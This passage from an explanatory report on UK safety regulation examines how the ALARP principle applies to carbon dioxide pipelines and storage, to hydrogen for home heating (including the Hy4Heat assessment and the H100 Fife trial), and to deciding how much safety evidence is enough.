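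Several research projects aimed to provide better data. The European project CO2PipeHaz developed methods for predicting pipeline failures and their consequences. In the COSHER project, a group of energy companies ruptured a buried pipe at Spadeadam, a test site in Cumbria. The pipe was 219 millimetres in diameter and contained dense-phase carbon dioxide at about 150 bar. Around 136 tonnes escaped in 204 seconds, and the visible cloud rose about 60 metres and spread about 400 metres from the crater. Modellers could compare their predictions with measurements from this large release, but one test on open ground covers only a few of the conditions along a real route.

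National Grid, which was planning a dense-phase pipeline in Yorkshire, ran a research programme named COOLTRANS. According to *Routeing of Dense Phase CO2 Pipelines in the UK* (Cooper, Barnett and colleagues, 2016), the programme began by reviewing how the British gas industry had developed its own code in the 1970s and 1980s. The industry had started from an American code and gradually adapted it, using experiments on how pipes fail and what happens afterwards. National Grid could therefore borrow the gas industry's research methods even where its rules did not fit.

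The fracture tests showed why this was necessary. Engineers put mixtures rich in carbon dioxide into steel pipes 914 millimetres in diameter, with walls 25.4 millimetres thick, then deliberately started a crack. In two tests, the crack ran into the test section and stopped. But the standard method for deciding how tough a natural gas pipe must be did not correctly predict the results, and the engineers concluded that it could not yet be used for dense-phase carbon dioxide. They later tested a 610-millimetre pipe like the one National Grid planned to lay, and the crack stopped again. This is good evidence for that pipe and mixture, but without a reliable formula, an operator with a different pipe or gas with more impurities may need another test.

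COOLTRANS also found that distance and weather affect the risk from carbon dioxide differently from the risk from natural gas. Heat from a gas fire falls off quickly with distance and depends little on the weather. A cloud of carbon dioxide drifts, so the area it reaches depends much more on wind, atmospheric conditions and the shape of the ground. Cooper and colleagues compared a typical gas pipeline with a large, thick-walled carbon dioxide pipeline. Close to the pipe, the risk from carbon dioxide was lower because thick walls fail less often. But it declined much more slowly with distance, leaving what they call a "long tail" of low risk that could affect many people.

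This matters for ALARP because a code based on natural gas focuses on people near the pipe. An operator may appear to have done enough if the risk at each house outside the minimum distance is very small, even though a single cloud could reach a whole village in unfavourable weather. Cooper and colleagues therefore called for more attention to societal risk, the chance of harming many people at once. They also identified details that could matter more than for natural gas, such as how long people spend outdoors, whether they shelter or try to escape, and where the operator puts isolation valves.

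Good practice for carbon dioxide pipelines was beginning to form by 2015, when the British Standards Institution revised PD 8010 with advice from National Grid's programme. The new edition moved carbon dioxide from Category C to Category E, the most hazardous category. It gave dense-phase carbon dioxide a substance factor of 2.0, compared with 0.3 for a Category C fluid, which makes the minimum distance nearly seven times as long for the same pipe and pressure.

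The factor of 2.0 was still largely a judgement. Cooper and colleagues explain that it lies between the factors for natural gas liquids, 1.25, and ammonia, 2.5, which is highly toxic. The code describes the value as informative and tells designers to support their choice with research. It also recommends a full risk analysis for the final design and requires designers to consider societal risk, so a dutyholder that only multiplied the distance by two would not have followed the code.

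### The rupture at Satartia

On the evening of 22 February 2020, a carbon dioxide pipeline ruptured near the village of Satartia, Mississippi. The American company Denbury used the pipeline, about 610 millimetres in diameter, to supply oil fields. After heavy rain, the ground on a steep slope had moved and overloaded a weld. The US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration found that the weather and terrain had kept the gas from dispersing quickly. A cloud moved towards the village, about a mile away. The authorities evacuated about 200 people, and 45 people sought hospital treatment, but nobody died.

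Denbury's model underestimated the area that a release could affect, so the company had not included Satartia in its plans for warning the public. Denbury also failed to tell local emergency services promptly about the rupture. Firefighters and police had to guess what the gas was, partly from reports of a green cloud and a smell of rotten eggs. They closed roads and evacuated people quickly, which may have prevented deaths.

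The comparison with natural gas would have been misleading here. American regulations use a simple formula for the area that a burning gas pipeline could devastate:

**Radius in feet = 0.69 × √(pressure × diameter²)**

The pressure is in pounds per square inch and the diameter in inches. For a 24-inch pipe at 1,450 pounds per square inch (100 bar), the radius is about 630 feet (190 metres). Satartia was roughly eight times as far away. The two distances reflect different harms, since the formula marks the zone where a fire could kill people or destroy buildings, and everyone at Satartia survived. But an emergency plan based on the gas formula would not have included Satartia, which needed evacuating.

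British researchers already knew about the mechanisms involved. Four years earlier, Cooper and colleagues had written that a cloud could reach distant populations in unfavourable weather and that the hazard was sensitive to terrain. Satartia showed that an operator could follow the methods of an industry that had run carbon dioxide pipelines for decades and still get the affected area badly wrong. The pipeline failed because of a landslide, which can also break a natural gas pipeline, and good practice for natural gas could have helped Denbury to deal with unstable ground.

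Engineers can use a single accident to identify which predictions need testing, but not to work out how often pipelines rupture or how wrong a typical model is. In 2025, Jeffrey invited specialists to compare their models with experiments in Skylark, a research project on carbon dioxide pipeline releases. The comparisons were to cover the flow from the crater and the spread of the cloud over simple and complex terrain. Participants would receive some of the experimental data if they signed a confidentiality agreement, and could publish the results jointly. Several groups could then check the models, although outsiders would still not have all the data.

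### Sixteen years to change the law

HSE first proposed to classify carbon dioxide as a dangerous fluid in the CD228 consultation, which closed in March 2010. HSE's *Consultation on Amendments to the Pipeline Safety Regulations 1996* based the argument on RR749, a study that had found carbon dioxide at 15 and 32 bar to be about as risky as natural gas at 7 bar. Natural gas pipelines at that pressure already had the extra duties. HSE also modelled carbon dioxide at 7 bar and found the risk only slightly lower than at 15 bar. It therefore saw little technical reason to set a minimum pressure and proposed to cover carbon dioxide at any pressure or temperature.

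HSE acknowledged that the calculations covered only one set of pipeline dimensions, and that knowledge and modelling were limited. It still considered the evidence sufficient for a precautionary approach. The main drawback of waiting was that companies would have designed their pipelines without knowing which rules would apply. HSE also tried to avoid burdening industries that already used carbon dioxide, and found that they generally moved it by vehicle, in cylinders or through pipework within a site.

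HSE hoped to change the law in October 2010 to make carbon dioxide a dangerous fluid, but the change did not happen then. The government cancelled its first competition to build a carbon capture plant in 2011 and a second in 2015, and National Grid never built its Yorkshire pipeline. The 1974 Act would still have required operators of any carbon dioxide pipeline to reduce risks so far as was reasonably practicable, and they would also have had to follow the general pipeline regulations. But HSE's advice on building near dangerous pipelines would not have applied, so a developer could have put houses beside a carbon dioxide pipeline without the local authority having to consult HSE.

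The government's first competition shows how a regulator can ask for stronger evidence before the law requires it. The competition documents required developers to demonstrate safety as if carbon dioxide were already a dangerous fluid and the major-accident regulations for industrial sites applied. The winner would also have had to give HSE technical information throughout the project to help it develop suitable standards. A competition could impose these conditions only on companies that wanted public money.

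HSE consulted again between June and August 2025, after the government had announced £21.7 billion for two groups of capture projects. Of the 77 responses, 40 supported classifying carbon dioxide as a dangerous fluid and fewer than ten opposed it. HSE (2026) confirmed that it would go ahead with the change. Many respondents wanted rules in proportion to the risk, and nine objected to basing the requirement for emergency shutdown valves on a pipe's diameter instead of its risk.

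The costs were harder to establish because no British carbon dioxide pipeline was operating. HSE had therefore extrapolated its estimates from oil and gas pipelines. It put the cost of preparing a major accident prevention document at about £28,000. Twelve respondents considered this too low, and four gave alternatives between £40,000 and £200,000. HSE had estimated £7,900 per pipeline for working with a local authority on emergency procedures, while three respondents suggested between £50,000 and £100,000.

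HSE raised both estimates by 25 per cent, to about £35,000 and £9,900. Each revised figure is still below every alternative that respondents offered. Respondents gave too few figures to establish a better average, and most people who answered the cost questions said they did not know. The case for regulation probably does not depend on these sums, which are small compared with the cost of building a pipeline. But the same problems could weaken any ALARP argument that relies on the cost of a precaution, because a reference hazard can be a poor guide to costs as well as to accidents, and the companies that know most about the costs have an interest in making them look high.

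HSE's *Regulating carbon capture utilisation and storage and offshore hydrogen production* states that the new regulations took effect on 6 April 2026. A pipeline that carries carbon dioxide as part of a capture project is now a major accident hazard pipeline. Its operator must:

- notify HSE before building or using the pipeline, and in certain other circumstances;
- prepare a major accident prevention document and keep it up to date;
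- make emergency arrangements;
- fit emergency shutdown valves where pipes at least 40 millimetres in diameter rise to an offshore installation.

The local authority must also prepare an emergency plan, and HSE can now advise on new buildings near the pipeline. These duties address some of the failures at Satartia, where responders did not know what they were dealing with. The operator still has to use models and experiments to establish how far a cloud will travel through a particular valley, and must show that any further protection would be grossly disproportionate.

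### Storage tanks and ports

The change in pipeline law did not cover storage on land. The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations, which require safety reports from the most hazardous industrial sites, do not list carbon dioxide as a dangerous substance. HSE explains that the regulations apply to a capture site only if it holds enough of some other dangerous substance. An operator could therefore store a large quantity of carbon dioxide without being required to produce a safety report, even though the pipeline leaving the site is subject to the full major-accident duties.

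Harper's calculations suggest that the tanks can be dangerous too. He estimated that the sudden failure of a large store could expose people to the dangerous toxic load as far as 50 to 400 metres away, with the longer distances for cold liquid. A release through a hole 50 millimetres wide could reach about 100 metres. Harper concluded that carbon dioxide had a major-accident potential similar to that of substances the law already controlled. His models were very uncertain, but HSE's preferred model gave longer distances than the commercial program, which strengthened the case for control.

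HSE recognised in 2010 that the rules for pipelines and storage sites should eventually be consistent, but postponed changing the site regulations until it had more evidence and the European Commission had considered the question. The gap may become more important if ships carry carbon dioxide from places without a pipeline, since ports would need tanks to hold it between deliveries. In *Critical review and recommendations for strengthening health and safety* (2025), Dbouk, Teagle and colleagues found that the site regulations exclude both carbon dioxide and its temporary storage in ports, and recommended that the government bring both within their scope. They also called for guidance to help harbour masters use their existing powers over dangerous cargoes. For now, a port operator must still reduce the risk from its tanks to ALARP under the 1974 Act, but has to decide for itself how much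 of the good practice for other hazardous liquids applies.

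## Hydrogen in gas networks: comparison with the fuel it would replace

Most British homes burn natural gas for heating, and it is impractical to capture the carbon dioxide from millions of separate boilers. Gas companies have proposed sending hydrogen through the pipes instead, because it burns without producing carbon dioxide. Britain has no established practice for piping pure hydrogen into homes, but it has long records of accidents with natural gas. The companies could therefore try to meet a comparative standard by showing that hydrogen would be no more dangerous than the natural gas it replaced. This goes further than using natural gas as a reference hazard for carbon dioxide pipelines, because hydrogen would replace natural gas and remove its existing risk.

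### How hydrogen leaks, ignites and explodes

Hydrogen is much lighter than methane, the main component of natural gas, and burns more readily.

| Property (approximate) | Methane | Hydrogen |
|---|---|---|
| Density compared with air | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Energy per cubic metre, compared with methane | 1 | 0.3 |
| Share of the air at which it can burn | 5 to 15% | 4 to 75% |
| Share at which it burns completely, with no air left over | 9.5% | 30% |
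| Smallest spark that can ignite it | 0.3 millijoules | 0.02 millijoules |
| Fastest speed of a smooth flame | 0.4 metres per second | 3 metres per second |

How much faster hydrogen escapes than methane depends on the kind of leak. Through a sizeable hole, the volume escaping per second is proportional to 1/√density. Methane is eight times as dense as hydrogen, so hydrogen escapes about √8, or 2.8, times as fast. Through a fine crack, viscosity matters more than density, and hydrogen escapes only about 1.2 times as fast. H21, a gas industry project on converting the networks, tested 215 used pipes, joints and fittings, of which 41 leaked. Every component that held methane also held hydrogen. Where engineers could compare the leak rates of the two gases, hydrogen escaped 1.1 to 2.2 times as fast.

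Hydrogen leaks faster than methane but carries so little energy per cubic metre that the leak releases slightly less energy. But whether the gas in a room can explode depends on its share of the air, not on its energy content. Suppose that 2 cubic metres of methane an hour leak into a kitchen that receives 20 cubic metres of fresh air an hour, and that they mix evenly. The methane settles at 2/(2 + 20), or about 9 per cent. Through the same hole, hydrogen could escape at 5.7 cubic metres an hour and reach 22 per cent. If the hole were three times as large, methane would reach 23 per cent, which is too rich to burn, although it would have passed through the flammable range on the way. Hydrogen would reach 46 per cent and could still explode. In real rooms, hydrogen builds up less than this calculation suggests, because it is so light that it rises and escapes quickly through openings near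 the ceiling.

A lit hob will ignite either gas, so hydrogen's low ignition energy matters more for weak sparks, such as those inside switches and motors. After ignition, hydrogen's fast flame gives the pressure less time to escape through windows and doors. Below about 8 per cent hydrogen in air, the flame tends to travel only upwards and leaves much of the gas unburnt, so the damage may be slight. At around 30 per cent, the explosion is much more violent than one with methane, and the flame may accelerate past the speed of sound, causing a detonation. SGN, the gas network company for Scotland and southern England, commissioned explosion tests in 2018. According to The Courier, the tests showed that a build-up of hydrogen ignited by a light switch could cause more damage and injury than methane if the home had no additional safeguards.

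Hydrogen also removes the danger of carbon monoxide poisoning from a faulty boiler, because it contains no carbon. The gas industry's *National Hydrogen Safety Assessment* uses HSE's incident statistics to estimate that carbon monoxide from natural gas heating and cooking will still kill about 1.5 people a year by 2032.

### Why Hy4Heat chose a comparison

In 2017, the government appointed a consortium led by the engineering company Arup for Hy4Heat, a programme to find out whether hydrogen could safely replace natural gas in homes and small businesses. No industry standard covered hydrogen in an existing gas network, so the consortium made its own risk assessment, which it completed in May 2021 and published as the *Safety Assessment*.

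Safety cases normally aim to show that risks are ALARP, but the consortium chose a different starting point because the rules for gas in the home had developed through precedent and accidents. For instance, experience rather than a safety case led to the requirement that new domestic appliances have a flame failure device, which cuts off the gas if the flame goes out. Hy4Heat concluded that the accepted risk from domestic gas "is not based on an ALARP assessment", so it required only that hydrogen should not increase that risk.

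Comparing the two fuels also cancels out some errors. If analysts overestimate how often people drill through gas pipes, they do so for both fuels, and the ratio between the two risks changes little. The comparison does not remove errors that affect only hydrogen, such as a wrong estimate of how easily a light switch ignites it.

### From a leak to an injury

Hy4Heat modelled a two-storey brick or stone terraced house with a basement and a converted loft. Terraced houses are the most common type in Great Britain, and most deaths and injuries from gas explosions happened in them. Many are structurally weak, and their owners may have altered them. The model included only leaks beyond the emergency control valve, which lets a household shut off its gas and marks the end of the public network.

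Analysts followed each possible leak through a chain of events, estimating how often a hole of a given size would appear, how far the gas would spread, whether anyone would smell it and act, whether it would ignite, and how badly the explosion would damage the house and injure people. Leak frequencies came from incident records, experiments and a questionnaire sent to the gas networks. The consortium's researchers compared how hydrogen and natural gas leaked from household joints, how they collected in cupboards and in a whole house, and whether electrical appliances ignited them.

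To estimate ignition, the analysts considered how many sparks or flames the gas might meet and how likely each was to ignite it. If there are *N* independent sources, each with a chance *c* of meeting the gas and a chance *p* of igniting it on contact, then:

**Chance of ignition = 1 − (1 − cp)ᴺ**

With 20 sources, *c* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.05, the result is about 10 per cent. Raising *p* to 0.5 gives 64 per cent. These inputs are invented, but they show why a gas that ignites ten times as easily on contact does not cause ten times as many explosions. A leak of either gas is more likely to ignite if it meets more sources.

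Hy4Heat assumed that hydrogen would use the same pipes, that leaks would have the same causes, and that people would react to them in the same way because the supplier would add the same smell. It decided against adding a colourant because of technical difficulties. Where the analysts had to rely on expert judgement, they used a worst-case estimate for hydrogen and a "cautious best estimate" for natural gas, so they expected the true risk from hydrogen to be lower than their result. This is a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, but it protects only against errors in the inputs that the analysts treated pessimistically, which do not include the assumption that people would react as they do now.

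Analysts could check the natural gas model against real accidents, but they could not do the same for the hydrogen model because no British homes ran on pure hydrogen. The nearest precedent is the town gas that Britain made from coal until the 1970s. It was about half hydrogen, but it also contained carbon monoxide and was burned in very different appliances.

### What two valves changed

The danger from a leak depends heavily on the size of the hole. According to Hy4Heat, 97 per cent of reported leaks come from holes no more than 2 millimetres wide, which do not produce a gas cloud large enough to injure anyone. Holes of 3 to 7 millimetres can create an explosive atmosphere in a small, badly ventilated room. Gas from larger holes can fill much of a house. People often cause these larger holes by damaging a pipe, sometimes deliberately.

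The consortium therefore proposed two excess flow valves for each home, one in the meter and the other in or just after the pipe from the street. Each would close if the flow exceeded 20 cubic metres an hour. Homebuilding & Renovating's *Hydrogen Boiler Explosion Claims Report ‘Cherrypicked’, Government Says* gives the predicted yearly totals without these valves, and Full Fact's *Headlines exaggerate danger of hydrogen boilers* gives the totals with them. The last column is the total with the valves divided by the total without them.

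| Fuel and measures | Explosions a year | People injured or killed a year | People harmed per explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas today | 9 | 17 | 1.9 |
| Hydrogen without the valves | 39 | 65 | 1.7 |
| Hydrogen with two valves | 26 | 16 | 0.6 |

The valves prevent a third of the hydrogen explosions but three-quarters of the injuries, because they stop the largest leaks, which cause the worst explosions. A flow of 20 cubic metres of hydrogen an hour carries about 67 kilowatts, roughly what Hy4Heat calculated for a leak through a 7-millimetre hole. The valves would not respond to most smaller leaks, since a boiler and a hob might draw as much gas in normal use. Fitting two valves protects against one sticking, but neither responds to a leak below its limit.

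Newspapers reported that hydrogen would cause four times as many explosions as natural gas, and the government complained that they had "cherrypicked" the study. Full Fact said that the valves made hydrogen no more dangerous than natural gas, which is correct for injuries, but the model still predicted almost three times as many explosions with the valves. Such a model also can't reliably distinguish 16 injuries from 17. The better argument for rough equality is that the analysts deliberately overestimated the hydrogen figure.

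Hydrogen also had an advantage in this comparison that does not come from the fuel. Conversion would replace every old appliance with a new one that had a flame failure device. Missing devices account for about 40 per cent of the fires and explosions that now start beyond the emergency control valve. Unlike the homes with natural gas, the homes with hydrogen would also have excess flow valves. A government could pay for the same improvements in homes that use natural gas. The comparison therefore shows that an upgraded hydrogen system could match today's gas system, but not that hydrogen is as safe as natural gas in an equally modern house.

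### HSE's review

The Gas Safety (Management) Regulations 1996 forbid a company to operate a gas network until HSE has accepted its safety case. But the regulations cover only gas that is wholly or mainly methane, so a company would need an accepted safety case to supply natural gas mixed with 20 per cent hydrogen, but not to supply pure hydrogen. The general duty under the 1974 Act still applied, so a trial operator had to show that it was protecting people.

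The government asked HSE to review the Hy4Heat evidence, and a specialist inspector summarised the result in a memo, *Hy4Heat* (HSE, 27 May 2021). There was no agreed procedure for such a review, and HSE's usual criteria for gas safety cases were unsuitable because they cover the network, not the pipes inside a house. HSE's specialists in fire, explosion and risk assessment questioned the evidence for about 12 months, and the consortium revised its work until the specialists had no outstanding objections.

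HSE concluded that the risks from hydrogen were no greater than those from natural gas in a limited range of situations. The building had to be a two-storey house of brick or stone, or a small business in similar premises, such as a corner shop. Hy4Heat had excluded blocks of flats, houses shared by several households, prefabricated buildings and buildings with mechanical ventilation. The conclusion also depended on a list of measures, including:

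- two excess flow valves, with a new hydrogen meter placed outdoors where possible;
- new appliances certified for hydrogen;
- a visual inspection and a leak test of the existing pipes;
- permanent vents of 10,000 square millimetres, about the size of a drinks coaster, within half a metre of the ceiling in rooms with gas appliances or substantial pipework;
- the same odorant as natural gas, plus hydrogen alarms for residents who could not smell it or who asked for one.

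The finding applies only under these conditions. If a resident blocks a vent to stop a draught, the house no longer matches the one that HSE considered. Hy4Heat ruled out vents that anyone could close completely to prevent this, but a trial operator would still have to check the vents.

HSE listed many matters that the assessment had not addressed because they concerned the network outside the house. They included the suitability of old pipes, protection against excess pressure, emergency services, staff training and the changeover from one gas to the other. The memo recommended a letter of assistance, in which HSE gives its view of safety evidence without approving or licensing the activity. The letter would confirm that the evidence was an adequate basis for designing trials and for assessing and managing their risks, provided the dutyholder applied it properly.

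Some contractors and other participants later described this letter as one of Hy4Heat's most important achievements. An evaluation for the UK government took it to show that there were no substantial safety barriers to demonstrating hydrogen heating. That conclusion goes beyond the memo, since HSE had left the whole upstream network for later. The letter did provide an expert opinion that trial operators could use without repeating a year of argument, and a fixed list of conditions that an inspector could check them against.

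### From one house to the whole network

A study of houses leaves out some of the risks of converting a town, because gas from a cracked pipe under the road can travel through the soil into a building whose own pipes are sound. Britain has been replacing old iron mains near buildings with polyethylene since 2002, so the risk also depends on how much iron is left at the time of conversion. None of the polyethylene items in H21's leak tests leaked, compared with over a quarter of the iron ones.

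H21 therefore compared the risks to the public from the two gases across Great Britain's distribution networks (Phillips, Halford and Oxley, *Comparison of the Risks associated with Natural Gas and Hydrogen Distribution Networks*). The analysts combined a model of leaks and explosions with data on the location of pipes, buildings and people. They began with the mains and the pipes leading to each property, then added leaks indoors. The model provided a baseline for measuring the benefit of further precautions, such as replacing particular metal pipes. An operator could then spend its money on the streets where replacement would prevent the most harm, which a national ratio of the two gases' risks would not identify.

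The engineering company DNV, which had worked on H21, then extended the analysis to almost the whole British distribution system. *Great Britain Distribution QRA Methodology Updates in CONIFER* describes the changes DNV made, partly in response to criticism from HSE's reviewers. The company added blocks of flats and non-domestic buildings, which Hy4Heat had largely left out. It also updated the failure rates for every part of the system and revised its models of how gas moves through soil, collects in buildings and explodes. It checked the natural gas predictions against the industry's operating experience.

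DNV's *Great Britain Distribution QRA Risk Predictions* covers pipes at up to 7 bar and the use of gas in buildings for heating and cooking. It excludes hydrogen production and storage, industrial use and the high-pressure transmission system. In a separate report, the gas networks considered each possible safety measure and justified adopting or rejecting it. This matters for ALARP because Hy4Heat had excluded cost-benefit analysis. The comparison could show that hydrogen with a given set of measures was about as safe as natural gas, but the networks also had to examine the measures they rejected to show that no further reduction in risk was reasonably practicable.

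The *National Hydrogen Safety Assessment* sets out the minimum general arrangements for converting a network and operating it safely. No company had chosen an area to convert, so the assessment describes an approach and leaves the detailed plans and safety cases for later. Conversion itself creates hazards. When engineers use hydrogen to push natural gas out of a pipe, the two gases may form layers instead of moving along cleanly. Researchers ran 32 sets of tests to find how fast the new gas must flow to prevent this, according to a report in the online library of the Institution of Gas Engineers & Managers.

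### HSE's national assessment

Before deciding whether hydrogen should heat homes, the government commissioned HSE to assess all of this evidence. HSE had told the industry, under 65 headings, what the evidence needed to show. The industry expected the result in mid-2025, but HSE finished in March 2026 and sent its assessment to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero.

*HSE's role on 100% hydrogen heating*, updated on 26 March 2026, states that ALARP governs the current gas system and will govern any use of hydrogen for heating, including trials. HSE had earlier advised the gas networks to base their evidence on the existing framework for major hazards. A comparison with natural gas can still support the argument, but ALARP is stricter than Hy4Heat's criterion because a network must keep reducing the risk where reasonably practicable, even after it equals that of natural gas.

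The assessment did not settle everything required for a conversion. In a written answer of 26 October 2026, recorded in UK Parliament's *Hydrogen* (2026), the minister Sir Stephen Timms said that HSE's research on its hydrogen models would continue into the 2027/28 financial year. HSE bases its planning advice on these models, and the results will determine whether it needs to change them or do more research. HSE is still improving its methods for other uses of hydrogen, but this does not mean that the evidence on kitchens was inadequate.

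The law would also need to change. HSE's *Future Hydrogen Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence, suggests extending the 1996 regulations to pure hydrogen, so that a network would need an accepted safety case. HSE also suggests extending the rules on gas installation, which already cover hydrogen in homes, to hydrogen in commercial premises. Neither suggestion is a formal proposal.

The government has not decided to supply homes with hydrogen. In May 2024 it shelved plans for a town-wide trial, according to Joule Post's *Your Hydrogen-Ready Boiler Still Burns Gas Today and May Never Switch* (2026). It had intended to consult the public on hydrogen heating in 2025, but Which? quotes it as saying in March 2026 that it would do so "in due course".

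### The H100 Fife trial

One smaller trial, SGN's H100 project, has gone ahead in Buckhaven and Denbeath, neighbouring communities on the coast of Fife in Scotland. An offshore wind turbine powers an electrolyser, which makes hydrogen from water. New pipes carry the hydrogen to about 300 homes whose occupants have chosen to take part. The natural gas network remains in place beside the new one.

SGN could reuse much of Hy4Heat's work. SGN's *Safety in homes* lists excess flow valves, outdoor meters, the familiar odour, extra ventilation where a home needs it and regular inspections by specially trained engineers. But SGN had to supply its own evidence for making, storing and distributing the hydrogen, which Hy4Heat had not covered. It put the whole argument in its Safety Dossier.

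The UK government explained in its overview of hydrogen heating that HSE has no power to approve or authorise a trial. If the evidence satisfied HSE, it would write to SGN, the energy regulator Ofgem and the energy department, and all three would consider its conclusions before the trial began. SGN announced in *Pioneering H100 Fife project passes major milestones* that HSE had issued a letter of assistance after assessing the dossier. SGN remains responsible for safety, and HSE can still take enforcement action if it finds a breach.

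The letter arrived as the project moved into commissioning, when engineers test the installed equipment. Homebuilding & Renovating's *Scotland urges UK not to rush hydrogen home heating decision* says residents were already using hydrogen boilers, but SGN's announcement reports only commissioning, and SGN is the better authority on its own project.

Even several years without an accident would be little evidence of how often hydrogen explodes. Hy4Heat's figure of 26 explosions a year across about 23 million homes with gas is equivalent to one every 2,900 years in a group of 300 homes, or one every 2,000 years without the valves. A trial of this size cannot distinguish between these rates. It can measure more frequent events, such as leaks at joints, faulty installation, false closures of the valves and residents covering their vents. These observations would check some of the model's inputs,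 including the assumption that people will react to a smell of hydrogen as they do to natural gas.

The new pipes make the trial safer but less informative, because SGN does not have to deal with old iron mains or switch a live network from one gas to another, as a national conversion would. The residents also volunteered, whereas in a town-wide conversion some households would accept hydrogen only because the company was about to turn off their gas. Those households might be less willing to put up with inspections and draughts.

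### Equal risk and cheap improvements

Suppose that hydrogen with two valves is as safe as natural gas, and that another cheap device would prevent half of the remaining injuries. ALARP requires the device unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, but the comparative standard does not. An operator that has shown only that hydrogen is as safe as natural gas has therefore not yet shown that it meets its legal duty.

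A hydrogen alarm in every home is a plausible example, since Hy4Heat recommended alarms only for residents who cannot smell the odorant or who request one. If universal alarms prevented 8 of the 16 yearly injuries, and each injury were valued as a death, which greatly overstates the benefit, the alarms would be worth about £18 million a year at HSE's current value of £2,264,000. With a disproportion factor of 10, the networks would have to spend up to £181 million a year, or about £79 per home over an alarm's ten-year life. With a factor of 2, the limit would be about £16 per home. On these assumptions, a £10 alarm would be compulsory and a £100 alarm would not. A realistic value for non-fatal injuries would lower both limits, and nobody has established that alarms would be so effective. But the decision depends on the alarm's price and performance, not on how many people natural gas injures.

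The comparative standard can also be too strict. Hydrogen might be somewhat more dangerous than natural gas in a block of flats even with every reasonable precaution in place. The extra risk could be lawful under ALARP if it remained tolerable, but the comparative standard would forbid it. If about 55 million people live in homes with gas, even the 65 injuries a year predicted without valves would give each person about a 1 in 850,000 chance of injury each year. Most injuries are not fatal, so the average risk of death would probably fall in HSE's "broadly acceptable" band. Some houses would have a higher risk than the average, and the ALARP duty still applies in that band, but the figures show that natural gas is a demanding benchmark because it is already so safe.

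The gas networks have a reasonable reply based on these figures. According to one study they submitted to HSE, the risk from indoor pipework is at the lower end of the broadly acceptable range, and existing controls are adequate provided that engineers take proper precautions when they convert each property. The networks also no longer rely on comparison alone, since their later evidence gives reasons for adopting or rejecting each measure. If those reasons are sound, the objection that equal risk does not prove ALARP no longer applies to their case, but it still applies to anyone who cites the 2021 comparison as sufficient.

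### Explosions, injuries and carbon monoxide

Whether hydrogen passes the comparative test depends on what the analyst counts. With two valves, hydrogen does about as well as natural gas on injuries and much worse on explosions. Hy4Heat left carbon monoxide poisoning out of the natural gas figures. Including it would shift the comparison in hydrogen's favour by the equivalent of one or two deaths a year.

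There are good reasons to give most weight to injuries, because the 1974 Act protects people and an explosion that harms nobody is mainly a matter for insurers. But the higher number of explosions makes the favourable injury result less reliable, because that result depends on details such as where people are standing and how strong the walls are. If the analysts were too optimistic about either, the explosions would harm more people than predicted. At the natural gas rate of 1.9 people harmed per explosion, 26 explosions would harm 49 people instead of 16.

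It is fair to count the carbon monoxide deaths that hydrogen would prevent, but alarms and well-maintained boilers can prevent many of them without hydrogen. Explosions can also kill neighbours who had no say in the choice of fuel, while carbon monoxide mostly harms people in the home with the faulty appliance. Adding these deaths into a single total hides that difference, whereas HSE's framework considers the risk to each individual separately from the chance of a multiple-casualty accident.

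### Whether electric heating counts as an alternative

A home heated by an electric heat pump has no gas to leak. Critics of hydrogen argue that it should be compared with heat pumps, since designers should start with the safest option. A campaign briefing published by Hydrogen Central concludes that hydrogen is less safe in homes than heat pumps. REGlobal adds that the proposed safety measures are impractical and disruptive for households.

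SGN responds in *Ensuring a safe hydrogen gas network* that every form of energy, including electricity, has its own risks, which the industry identifies and manages. This is true, since electrical faults cause fires and shocks, but it does not show that the risks are similar in size. That would require an estimate of the yearly injuries from electric heating to compare with Hy4Heat's figure of 16.

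The networks have a stronger argument based on who owes the duty. ALARP governs how a gas company runs its business. It does not normally require the company to leave that business or to install heat pumps in other people's houses. If it did, a regulator could refuse almost any activity, including the supply of natural gas, by naming a safer one.

This argument can protect a company that has already been asked to supply hydrogen, but it doesn't help a government that is still deciding whether to ask. The comparison with natural gas assumes that people would otherwise keep burning it, yet hydrogen is being considered because they are supposed to stop. If most homes would otherwise switch to heat pumps, supplying them with hydrogen would preserve a risk of explosion that the switch would have removed, even if hydrogen were exactly as safe as today's gas.

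The National Infrastructure Commission's *Technical annex* (2023) compares hydrogen with heating systems that do not use it. The Commission, which advised the government on infrastructure, treated safe use as a minimum threshold and left the assessment of safety to others. Assuming that the networks were safe, it required hydrogen to perform better than the alternatives on criteria such as cost, and it advised against supporting hydrogen. Differences in safety between systems that met the threshold therefore had no effect on the choice. HSE judges whether a hydrogen network could operate safely. Unless the government itself compares the safety of hydrogen and electric heating, the extra risk of hydrogen could be left out of both HSE's judgement and the Commission's comparison.

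## How much evidence is enough

An engineer who designs a pressure vessel to a recognised code knows when the analysis is finished, because the code lists the required calculations, inspections and tests. Without a code, the engineer can always simulate another accident or test another sample, and the 1974 Act does not specify when the work may end. A regulator may therefore keep asking for evidence that no longer makes anyone safer, or accept a case before anyone has looked hard enough for its faults.

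### Why the ALARP test does not settle it

The gross disproportion test limits what a dutyholder must spend on safety measures, but not what it must spend on proving it has done enough. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) applies the test in full where standards are missing or an accident could be severe, but gives no formula for deciding when a disproportion is "gross".

The operator of a familiar activity may be able to stop gathering evidence sooner, because ONR does not usually follow up a risk that is broadly acceptable. This applies only if the activity is not "new, novel, or complex", so the operator of a first-of-a-kind plant cannot rely on it, however low the plant's estimated risk.

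One sensible limit is to gather evidence only if it could change a decision and costs less than the measure in dispute. In the hypothetical toxic tank example, the company could avoid building its £1 million wall by showing that the tank would rupture less often than about once in 41,000 years. Tests are worth trying if they cost £50,000, but if they cost £1.5 million, the company should just build the wall. The drawback is that companies will install unnecessary equipment when a regulator's questions are expensive to answer.

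### The case that regulators ask too much

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce found that this was happening. The Prime Minister set it up in 2025 under the economist John Fingleton to speed up nuclear projects without compromising safety. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) reported that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and that regulation was central to the decline.

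Fingleton describes ALARP as sometimes working like a ratchet. Operators treat ONR's guidance as a list of requirements, and expect an extra control or study to cost less than a dispute with the regulator. Inspectors and designers then treat the features of the newest plant as good practice for the next one, so the standard rises even though the risk has not. Operators also sometimes assume what the regulator thinks without checking. One rejected modular manufacturing, which could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would dislike it, but the regulator told the Taskforce that nobody had asked.

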